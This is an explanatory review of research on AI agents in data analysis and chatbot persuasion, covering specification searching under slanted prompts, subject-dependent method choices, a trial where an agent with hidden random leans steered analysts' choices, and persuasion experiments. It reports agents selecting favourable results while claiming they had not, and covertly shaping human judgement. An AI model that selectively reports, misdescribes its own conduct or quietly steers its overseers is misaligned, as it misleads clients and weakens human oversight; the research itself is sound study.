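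Much of the variety in methods came from using two models. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet chose one family of measures, and all of the Claude Opus agents chose another. An office that uses only one model would see less disagreement and might assume from the agreement that the method is uncontroversial.

Agreement can also come from copying. When agents revised their work after written reviews by other agents, 42% changed a measure, but the spread of results stayed about the same. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five top-rated reports. Of the agents measuring volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars.

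### The design layer and the verdict layer

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* distinguishes two stages at which an analysis is open to influence. The design layer is the choice of analyses to run, including the measures, sample and model. The verdict layer is the step from the estimates to a conclusion. An analyst can link the two layers by setting a rule in advance, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if four of six estimates are negative and significant.

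In one test, the prompt described the agents as a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws. Claude Code tended to include more countries, and Codex more often adjusted for lasting differences between countries. With only 20 runs, no individual shift was large enough to rule out chance. The average estimate barely changed for either agent. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in five runs instead of two, and Codex in four instead of three, but these differences could also be due to chance. The stated belief therefore appeared to affect the agents' choice of methods without changing their results.

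*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found a much stronger effect on the same question. It also covered coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a short statement of one belief and 20 received a statement of the opposing belief. All 160 were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten specifications, seeing its earlier results as it went, and then picked one of the 100 to report.

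Agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 gap that Miao and colleagues calculated for human teams. The human figure is a loose benchmark because Miao and colleagues sorted teams by whether the teams expected the hypothesis to be true, not by their views on immigration policy. A gap of 0.008 remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship.

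In the logs, the two sides' first-round results were nearly identical. They diverged as each side tried more of the specifications that suited its belief. For example, specifications based on immigration flows were much more likely to give a positive result, and pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using them. The final choice of what to report then widened the gap. The gap arose at the design layer, since the reported estimates themselves differed.

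Most of the reports would have passed an ordinary check. An agent from a different company passed 137 of the 160, after another agent had fixed errors in the reports' uncertainty calculations. People with PhD-level statistical training reviewed 40 of the reports, and a majority of reviewers passed 31. These reviewers agreed only moderately, and they had to judge only whether a serious error made the estimate untrustworthy. They saw a summary of the chosen specification and nothing about the other 99. A reviewer with that information can tell whether a method is reasonable, but not why the agent chose it.

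Differences in design probably explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Miao and colleagues compared opposing beliefs, while *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* compared one belief with none. Miao and colleagues also required their agents to search for ten rounds and then pick a single result. The other paper averaged all the estimates in a run, which would hide a one-sided choice of headline result. The studies also used different models, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

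### Asking for a particular kind of result

Instructing an agent to look for particular results has a clearer effect than telling it what to believe. The slanted prompt mentioned earlier from *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* asked agents to select the defensible results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from two to 18 out of 20, while the share of its estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. Codex's supportive verdicts rose from three to five.

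The slanted prompt changed how Claude Code drew conclusions from its results. The agent rarely relaxed a rule it had set itself, but it more often used no rule at all. Ten of its 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan under the ordinary prompt, and only two did under the slanted prompt. In one run the agent admitted that the conclusion depended on how it summarised the results, then used a looser count instead of the test that its own main specification required.

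Bertran and colleagues tested the same distinction on a larger scale, with 4,946 runs across four models and three datasets. Within each dataset, all the agents had to estimate the same precisely defined quantity, which removes the problem Engzell raised. Depending on the run, the prompt called the hypothesis implausible, gave no opinion, called it plausible, asked for supporting specifications within normal practice, or encouraged an aggressive search for support.

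Changing "implausible" to "plausible" in the prompt made only a modest difference. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was higher under the most aggressive prompt than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on a question about television news and by 66 points on a trial of AI coding tools. The prompts led agents both to search through specifications for lower p-values and to overstate what they had found.

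An AI auditor rejected 53% and 57% of the runs under the two prompts that asked for support, compared with 21–23% under the other three. Unlike the reviewers in the study by Miao and colleagues, this auditor read the full record of each run, which probably helped it catch more, though the agents had also been told to do something worse. Screening out the rejected runs reduced the differences between prompts but did not eliminate them.

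A request that favours neither side can still lead to false findings. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test chosen in advance would be significant about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. The influence is at the design layer, because the agents picked the test after seeing the data. An official who asks for "the most interesting finding" in a new dataset makes much the same request.

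### When the subject changes the method

The subject alone can also change an agent's conclusion, as the medical experiment in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* has already illustrated. The full study ran four agents 1,800 times on invented medical, election and military data. In the medical task, the agents had to judge whether an exposure caused throat cancer, and the prompt called the exposure alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "exposure X". When asked beforehand, all four models rated alcohol the most likely cause and the vaccine the least likely.

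In the main version of the data, the exposure was harmful, and adjusting for doctor's visits and medication after the exposure hid some of the harm. Some agents made this adjustment far more often when the exposure was the vaccine than when it was alcohol. They could have had an honest reason if they thought that visits played a different role after vaccination. To test this, the paper used a second version in which the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment made it look harmful. An agent with a settled view about vaccines would make the same choice about adjusting for visits and medication after vaccination in both versions. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent's preferred specification included the adjustment.

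| Agent | Harmful exposure: alcohol | Harmful exposure: vaccine | Harmless exposure: alcohol | Harmless exposure: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the adjustment hid harm, GLM-5.2 and Gemini used it more often for the vaccine than for alcohol. In the second version, where the adjustment made harm appear, they used it only for alcohol. Claude Opus used it mainly for the vaccine when it hid harm, and not at all in the second version. A fixed view of how vaccines work does not easily explain these patterns, which suggest that the result affected the choice of method. The problem is not inevitable, because GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the adjustment, and its verdicts in the medical and military tasks hardly depended on the names. Its conclusions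 did shift in the election task, however.

In GLM-5.2, the only model tested this way, clearer requests reduced the gap in yes-or-no conclusions from 88 to 54 percentage points. The gap between the alcohol and vaccine estimates, measured as odds ratios, fell proportionally more, by nearly two-thirds, from about 0.41 to 0.15. Some of the remaining influence may therefore be on the verdict rather than the estimate, although a small difference between estimates can also flip a yes-or-no answer when the evidence is close to the threshold.

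### Whether cheap analysis makes research better

One argument for using agents is that they save time and money. The human study that Gao and Xiao imitated needed 343 researchers and about 27 years of combined work, while their 150 agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. Agents can also do the technical work well. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), which covered 54 published papers, Claude Code completed 93.4% of the reproduction tasks correctly and Codex 62.1%.

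Analysts can use AI agents to check inexpensively how far a conclusion depends on the method before anyone acts on it. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the possible methods, a second rejects the indefensible ones before seeing any results, and a third runs a selection of the rest. They applied it to ten papers from a leading management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper. The direction of the published effect was usually the same under other methods, but its statistical significance often was not. For two papers, none of the methods run supported the published conclusion. Five papers contained claims of robustness that their own data did not support.

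The ten papers were not a random sample, and the agents made mistakes, including an invalid test that another agent caught. Even so, few human reviewers have time to run 100 alternative versions of a paper's main analysis. A ministry could have agents do this for the evidence behind a single expensive policy.

Searching through many specifications can also help an analyst who already knows what answer they want. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level and there is no real effect, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Results from the same data are correlated, so the real chance is usually lower, but an agent can run far more than 20 specifications. In the study by Miao and colleagues, running 100 took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The reader sees only one report, and publishing the code doesn't reveal the other specifications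 if it only reproduces the chosen one.

Miao and colleagues accept this, but argue that agents also make selection easier to detect because they can record every analysis they try. They propose an "m-value", which measures how extreme a reported result is among all the analyses that pass review. An m-value of 0.05 means the result is among the most extreme 5%. On immigration, 40% of the human teams' significant results fell in that range, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues read this as a sign of selective reporting by the humans.

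When a human analysis looks extreme beside the agents' analyses, the agents' range could also be too narrow. The comparison includes only specifications that agents thought of, so a human method that no agent used may look extreme for that reason alone. In Miao and colleagues' study, about 20% of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents didn't use. Their agents also had to vary seven preset choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that when Bertran and colleagues gave agents more freedom, about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from their analyses didn't fit the paper's list of categories.

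Gunsilius and colleagues take a different approach, which needs no list of reasonable methods. They run the agent again on subsamples of the data and check whether it picks the same analysis more often when the result looks good. Call λ the rate at which it picks the analysis on favourable subsamples, divided by the rate at which it picks it overall. If there is no real effect, the chance of a p-value this low, given that the agent chose the analysis, is:

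corrected p-value = λ × reported p-value

If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5%. Asking the agent about its own conduct is less reliable, since some agents strongly selected results while claiming that they had not. But the correction assumes that nobody changed the prompt after seeing results, and people who use agents at work routinely do so.

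AI agents can therefore make selection easier or harder to detect, depending on what information the reader has. A reviewer with the data, the prompt and the full record of the run can now uncover choices that a human analyst would never have written down. A minister usually has only the final report, and whoever holds the records is best placed to hide a one-sided search. Publishing the results of many specifications, a safeguard discussed later, would give the minister some of the missing information.

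The agents in these experiments also worked unsupervised. An economist supervising the agent could have told it to leave out the doctor's visits because they came after the vaccination, but only if she noticed that the agent had included them and trusted her own view over the agent's.

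## A randomised trial of analysts working with an agent that took sides

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how often professionals overrule an agent that they supervise. The 86% figure used earlier to explain the lean effect comes from this trial. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences, analysed a dataset with an AI agent and then advised a client. Each agent took a side on every judgement call. A coin flip had decided which side, and the analysts didn't know this.

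### The task and the hidden leans

The client was a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory programme for its members. The analysts had to estimate how much the programme raised productivity, then recommend rolling it out to every farm or discontinuing it. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* reports that the task set a threshold of a 3–4% improvement. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the data were synthetic and the work took about an hour. The agent was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8.

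Each analyst had to make four decisions about method before reaching an estimate. Turner reproduces Anthropic's list of the options. One decision was whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating cost, the choice that can change the result from a success to a slight failure.

Another choice was how to compare farms that had taken the advice with farms that hadn't, since the two groups may have differed from the start. "Levels adjustment" compares their productivity directly and corrects for measured differences, such as size or soil. "Difference-in-differences" compares how much each group's productivity changed. If advised farms went from 5.0 to 5.5 tonnes per hectare while the others went from 4.0 to 4.3, the estimated effect would be 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 tonnes. Levels adjustment gives a wrong estimate if the groups differ in ways nobody measured,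 and difference-in-differences does if the advised farms' productivity would have risen faster anyway.

The analysts also chose whether the estimate should cover the cooperative's full membership or only the enrolled farms. Farms that sign up for advice may be those with the most to gain from it, so an estimate based on them can overstate the benefit to other farms. But that estimate is the better one if the cooperative wants to know whether the programme helped the people who used it.

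The last of the four decisions was whether to weight farms by production or count each farm equally. Suppose one large farm grows 900 tonnes and gains 1%, while nine small farms grow 100 tonnes between them and gain 6% each. Weighting by production gives an average gain of 1.5%, and counting each farm equally gives 5.5%. The first figure describes the cooperative's harvest and the second its typical member, and a threshold of 3–4% lies between them.

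For each analyst, separate coin flips set the agent's lean on each of these decisions and on the final recommendation, giving 32 possible combinations. The researchers wrote the leans into the system prompt. The agent had to make the best honest case for its side without distorting the data, and change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. Because the leans were random, the agent's side carried no information about which option was better.

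### How often the analysts followed the agent

The analysts followed the agent 86% of the time on the four method decisions. OBOZ.UA gives the rate for each decision. If the coin flips divided the analysts evenly, each rate equals 50% plus half the lean effect, as explained earlier, so the lean effect can be calculated from the rate.

| Decision | Options | Followed the agent | Implied lean effect |
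|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost, or yield per hectare | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | By production, or per farm | 90% | 80 points |
| Comparison method | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | Full membership, or enrolled farms | 81% | 62 points |

The implied effects average 72.5 points, which is consistent with the 72 the paper reports. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is five or six people out of 50, so it is weak evidence that some decisions are easier to influence than others.

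The conversations help to explain the high rates. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one, and Herdagdelen and colleagues suspect that many analysts had no view yet. On 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely volunteered reasons why a competent colleague might choose differently. In a passage Cornelißen quotes, the paper explains that the agent influenced analysts by "making the case for only one option".

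Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgements towards it, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The comparison fits in that the agents spoke first, but they also gave reasons, which an anchor doesn't need in order to work. The trial had no group whose agent merely named an option, so it can't separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of the reasons.

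Some analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they switched in 60% of cases when the agent then disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. The paper's own estimate of the difference is 53 percentage points.

The switching figures are based on far fewer decisions than the 86%. Fifty analysts made about 200 method decisions, and if the agent spoke first on 77% of them, analysts spoke first on roughly 46. The agent would have disagreed on about half of those, so the 60% probably means that analysts changed their minds around 14 times. The effect is too large to dismiss as chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

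The same figures suggest that having a view beforehand made analysts somewhat harder to sway. Those who gave their opinion before the agent did ended up on its side in about three-quarters of cases, including cases where the agent had agreed with them from the start. Since the average was 86%, the other analysts must have ended up on the agent's side nearly nine times in ten. However, who spoke first was not randomised, and people who volunteer an opinion may be harder to sway anyway.

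### The effect on the recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the final advice. When it favoured rollout, 54% of the analysts recommended rollout, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing. In the main statistical model, the effect was 17 percentage points with a p-value of 0.069, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance.

TecnoAndroid adds that the main model adjusts for some participant characteristics, and that the p-value without this adjustment was 0.037. It describes both tests as one-tailed, meaning they count only effects in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, to 0.14 with the adjustment and 0.07 without it. With only one recommendation from each analyst, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of this size, so it neither establishes direct influence on the recommendation nor rules it out.

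The researchers also tested whether the agent could lead people to make a recommendation that contradicted their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, but it too could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

One likely reason for the weaker effect is that the analysts by then had a number and a threshold to compare it with. An analyst who has estimated a gain of 5%, for a client that wants at least 4%, has little left to decide. But the agent had already influenced the choices that produced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the agent's leanings on method to predict whether each analyst would recommend rolling out or discontinuing the programme. The predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

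This result is weaker evidence than the 86%. TecnoAndroid mentions a third option, prolonging the programme, which implies that some analysts chose neither rollout nor discontinuation. About 45% of all analysts recommended rollout. If they were the 61% majority among those who chose one of the two main options, that group had only about 37 people, and the improvement from 61% to 82% is about eight more correct predictions. The result is still plausible, because simple arithmetic can produce a similar one.

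### How choices of method can decide a recommendation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst who chooses option A on all four method decisions estimates that the programme raises productivity by 2.0%. Switching to option B raises that estimate by 1.2 percentage points for the measure of productivity, 0.8 for the comparison method, 0.6 for the farms covered and 0.4 for the weighting. The cooperative will expand the programme if the estimate is at least 3.5%.

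The estimate ranges from 2.0% to 5.0%, depending on the analyst's choices. A recommendation to expand requires at least 1.5 points from the B options. Seven combinations meet this threshold because they include B on the measure of productivity and on at least one other decision. An eighth has B on everything except the measure of productivity, which adds 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8 points. Eight of the 16 combinations therefore lead to expansion, so an analyst who picked options at random would recommend it half the time.

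Now suppose that the agent favours B throughout, and that the analyst follows it with a probability of 86% on each decision, independently of the others. The chance that she recommends expansion is:

0.86 × (1 − 0.14³) + 0.14 × 0.86³ ≈ 0.95

The first term is the chance that she chooses B on the measure of productivity and on at least one of the other three decisions. The second is the chance that she chooses A on the measure of productivity but B on the other three. Without mentioning expansion, the agent has raised the chance of it from 50% to about 95%.

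The same method gives the chance for other sets of leans:

| Decisions on which the agent favours B | Chance of recommending expansion |
|---|---|
| All four | 95% |
| Measure of productivity and one other | 77% |
| All except measure of productivity | 69% |
| Measure of productivity only | 31% |
| None | 5% |

The chance of expansion differs by about 89 percentage points between an agent that always favours B and one that always favours A. This is larger than the 72-point effect on any one decision because the analyst can reject one of the agent's suggestions and still end up above the threshold.

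If coin flips set the four leans, as in the trial, someone who knew only the leans could predict the recommendation correctly 82% of the time. The match with the trial's figure is a coincidence, since the example uses invented increments and has a baseline of 50%, compared with 61% in the trial. But the example shows that leans on method could predict recommendations this well even if the agent had no direct influence on the recommendations.

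The 95% chance of expansion also assumes that the decisions are independent, but an analyst who trusts the agent on one decision probably trusts it on the next. In the extreme case, where 86% of analysts always followed an agent that favours B and the rest never did, the chance would be 86%.

Neither recommendation in this example involves a mistake, so a reviewer would have to calculate the estimate using the other methods to discover that the advice depends on the method.

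Real analyses can be this sensitive. When Nesta, a British innovation charity, compared agents' work with its own analysts' on a difference-in-differences study, choices about the model changed the main estimate by up to 100%. Nesta did not consider the variation wrong in itself. It worried more that its analysts had found violations of the method's core assumptions, while no agent reached that conclusion in any run. In the farm trial, the researchers had made sure that both options were defensible. An analyst at work has to establish that herself, and an agent may wrongly reassure her that her choice is sound.

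### What the analysts reported afterwards

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. But when they explained those decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Of those who completed the closing questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

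According to OBOZ.UA, the agent had influenced this group's choices about as much as those of people who credited it with the leading role. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to its influence. Confidence was also a poor guide, because analysts who had followed the agent's lean every time were as sure of their recommendation as the others. Cornelißen reports that none of them suspected the agent had been instructed to take sides.

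The 15% figure is easy to overinterpret. An analyst who has to explain why she measured yield per hectare will naturally talk about land, and she can leave out the agent without denying its influence. Because there are only a few good reasons to prefer either measure, some analysts would have given the agent's reasons without hearing them, though chance is a less likely explanation for the nearly identical wording. An analyst who has come to believe an argument can also honestly call the conclusion her own.

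People misjudge what has influenced them even when AI is not involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as they influenced the students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

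Turner concludes from the farm trial that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. This is a problem for any office that depends on staff to declare that influence. An analyst could sincerely write "AI assisted with the coding; the judgements are my own" even if a different set of coin flips would have led her to the opposite recommendation.

### How far the result applies

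The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* notes that Herdagdelen and colleagues deliberately strengthened the agent's leanings to measure their effect. The trial measured what happens when an agent argues for one side, but not how often agents do this in ordinary work, where they might set out both options or do whatever the analyst asks.

Ordinary agents still favour particular options, though. Without assigned leans, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so an analyst who left the decisions to it would almost always get that set. It is unknown how hard such an agent would argue for its choices or how many analysts would resist.

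The trial covered one task and one model, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Just under a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. An official who has spent ten years on farm programmes would probably know whether members care more about land or money, and might give up that view less easily. If she knew less statistics than the participants, she might also defer more to the agent on the choice between levels adjustment and difference-in-differences. The trial can't show whether either is true. No real programme depended on the answer, and analysts may question an agent more when a mistake would have consequences.

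The group that used the agent was also partly self-selected. The researchers recruited 61 analysts, and 11 chose to work without an agent. The other 50 may have been more willing than their colleagues to accept an agent's advice. Self-selection doesn't undermine the comparison between leans, because coin flips set the leans among the 50, but it limits what we can learn from the trial about reluctant users.

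Analysts who used the agent took a median of 65 minutes, against 90 for those who didn't. Three of the 50 users made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 non-users. Mediafax reports that the non-users had less experience on average, which may explain some of the difference, so the comparison is not reliable evidence that the agent helped. If the agent did prevent errors, an office using it could produce work that is more accurate but less independent.

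A smaller concern is that Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had already started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing their tests after seeing the data. Choosing tests this way is very unlikely to have produced an effect of 72 points. It could matter for the effect on the recommendation, where only one of the adjusted and unadjusted tests is significant at the 5% level, but the researchers treated the less favourable of the two as their main result.

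### Whether following a sound argument is a failure of judgement

TecnoAndroid objected that an analyst who follows a convincing and methodologically sound argument hasn't given up her autonomy. That seems right for any one analyst in the trial. Both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly, so she made no mistake by agreeing. She also had no reason to suspect that a coin flip had decided which option the agent argued for. Someone who believes that a capable adviser has weighed both options has good grounds for following the advice.

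The paper's abstract concludes that, whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along", the agent's random leans settled most of the analysis, and the analysts' own accounts often failed to reflect this. This is a claim about what determined the results, so it can hold even if no analyst reasoned badly.

Analysts whose agents took opposite sides chose differently even though their options were the same, so the merits of the options can't explain the difference. Analysts who had compared the options themselves would have been much less likely to let the agent's side affect their choice.

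Letting the agent choose between two statistical models loses nothing if they are equally good and the client has no reason to care which is used. Human judgement on such questions can be arbitrary too. The teams that studied immigration and welfare chose different methods without any AI, and an analyst may prefer difference-in-differences only because her supervisor taught it. This defence of the agent is weaker for the choice between land and money, or between the total harvest and the typical member, because the cooperative has a stake in those choices. An analyst who noticed them could have asked the cooperative which it preferred.

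The argument also depends on where an agent's ordinary preferences come from. Following a model that prefers the same five options may improve the work if it prefers them because they suit the task best, but if the preference comes from habits in its training text, following it replaces many analysts' different habits with those of a single model. The Insider quotes the paper's warning that AI preferences could influence important policy decisions even though nobody chose those preferences. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases*, relaying Al Jazeera's coverage, adds that Herdagdelen and colleagues are particularly concerned about decisions on AI safety.

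An analyst who adopts an agent's arguments can also mislead whoever receives the advice. As Cornelißen explains, organisations treat a signature on a recommendation as evidence that someone has reached an independent judgement. A minister with a chatbot's analysis and an economist's signed report may think two sources agree. If the economist adopted her agent's arguments, and the agent runs on the same model as the chatbot, the minister has something closer to one source.

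Before putting his name to an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. An analyst could follow her agent on all four decisions and still meet this standard, because it doesn't depend on where an argument came from. On 39% of decisions, however, the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. They would find the standard hard to meet on those decisions unless they had considered the other option without telling the agent.

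## How conversation with AI changes people's views on policy

The farm trial, which tested one agent on 50 analysts, was too small to show what makes an AI system persuasive. Experiments on the general public are large enough. In most of them, people discuss a policy issue with a chatbot, and researchers measure how much their opinions change.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest of these studies. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and four universities ran three experiments covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

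Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100, and did so again at the end. In between, those in the treatment group talked to a model that had instructions to win them over to a particular stance. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the groups afterwards:

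persuasive effect = average agreement after a persuasive conversation − average agreement in the control group

If the treatment group averages 59 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 9 points. Everyone could have moved by 9 points, or a fifth could have moved by 45 while the rest did not change. The average effect across the conditions tested was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the stance beforehand.

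Talking to GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Discussing a policy option with a chatbot may therefore influence an official more than only reading the chatbot's summary of it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models and their instructions to see what increased the effect:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
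|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Sending the reply most likely to persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| Sending the reply most likely to persuade (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

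Later training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be equally large, yet the gap in persuasive effect between them exceeds the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a reward model on past conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the user's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, so an organisation doesn't need a leading model to build a persuasive chatbot.

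Personalisation helped surprisingly little, adding no more than a point by any method. Some models received the user's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received the user's age, education and party. This is consistent with the finding that chatbots tailor their answers to a minister's politics, because in those tests the model could change its position to suit the user, whereas here it had to defend a fixed position and could change only the arguments.

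Giving the user plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies tested. Appealing to the user's moral values and drawing out the user's views before arguing both did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with only eight strategies to compare, the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The number of claims is a plausible explanation for the effect, but this correlation alone is weak evidence for it.

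### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, where the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, the models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation had about six claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

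The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that makes many claims eventually runs out of reliable ones and uses weaker ones. If that is right, an official who checks every fact in a chatbot's argument will remove the errors but probably leave most of its influence.

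A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial shift in their views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in three countries in which the effects also partly lasted for over a month. The immediate effect may matter more for policy advice, because an adviser might write her recommendation the same afternoon, before the new opinion can fade.

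### Chatbots compared with skilled people

Some studies have compared AI systems with people who persuade for a living. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans written messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. Political consultants wrote some of the messages, and GPT-4 wrote the others, either in the role of a Democrat or Republican or in no role.

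Matching GPT-4's role to the reader's party made no significant difference overall. Participants recognised which party it was playing only 46% of the time, so the imitation may have been too poor to help. But the messages GPT-4 wrote without a role beat the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and by 2.4 points when arguing against one. The advantage came from right-leaning positions, such as support for deportations, while GPT-4 and the consultants were about equal on left-leaning ones. This pattern might have been different with other consultants.

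Early comparisons of chatbots with campaign videos gave mixed results. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a chatbot was no more persuasive than videos of 30 to 60 seconds. In an experiment that began in August 2025, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer chatbots were more persuasive than a human advocate's video on immigration.

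The best evidence comes from live text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI models arguing for the same ten British policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three of the debaters later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

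| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared. This is stronger evidence that the volume of information matters than the earlier correlation was, because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of the replies' length or speed.

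Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more factual claims per conversation but did not significantly improve their results. If each claim added 0.3 points, the extra claims would have gained them only about half a point, which the experiment could easily have missed.

### When nobody tells the model to persuade

In all these experiments, the models had instructions to persuade. Officials mostly ask chatbots for information, so it matters whether a model also changes people's opinions when it is only answering questions.

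Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, began by measuring the political positions of 43 models. They asked the models to vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a national survey, then compared the responses with those of legislators, justices and voters. Most models looked moderate compared with the justices but close to strong Democrats compared with the voters. A model's moderate average often combined strongly liberal positions on some issues with strongly conservative positions on others. Mistral Nemo, for example, was very liberal on immigration and healthcare but very conservative on policing and gun control.

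An early version of the paper reported that such models influence people who only want information. In an experiment with 1,500 Americans in early 2025, about two-thirds of participants' messages to the chatbot were requests for information. Participants who used it were 5 percentage points more likely to end up agreeing with its measured position than those who didn't.

A later experiment with 1,523 participants overturned that conclusion. For each of four topics, Aldahoul and colleagues picked models with strongly liberal or conservative positions. They told some models to argue for one side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. After three minutes of conversation, participants said whether they supported a policy. Models that weren't told to take a side had no detectable effect (an estimated −0.2 points), and the researchers could rule out an effect as large as the smallest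 one they had defined in advance as meaningful. Telling models to argue for a side increased the effect by 10.6 points.

The models may have had no effect because they hardly expressed their positions, rather than because participants resisted those positions. Only 50% of the conversations with uninstructed models ended on the side that the model's measured position implied, compared with 60% when the model had been told to argue for it. A model can pick a side in a forced-choice survey and still give balanced answers to someone who asks about gun control. An agent that has to choose a statistical method, like the one in the farm trial, can't stay neutral.

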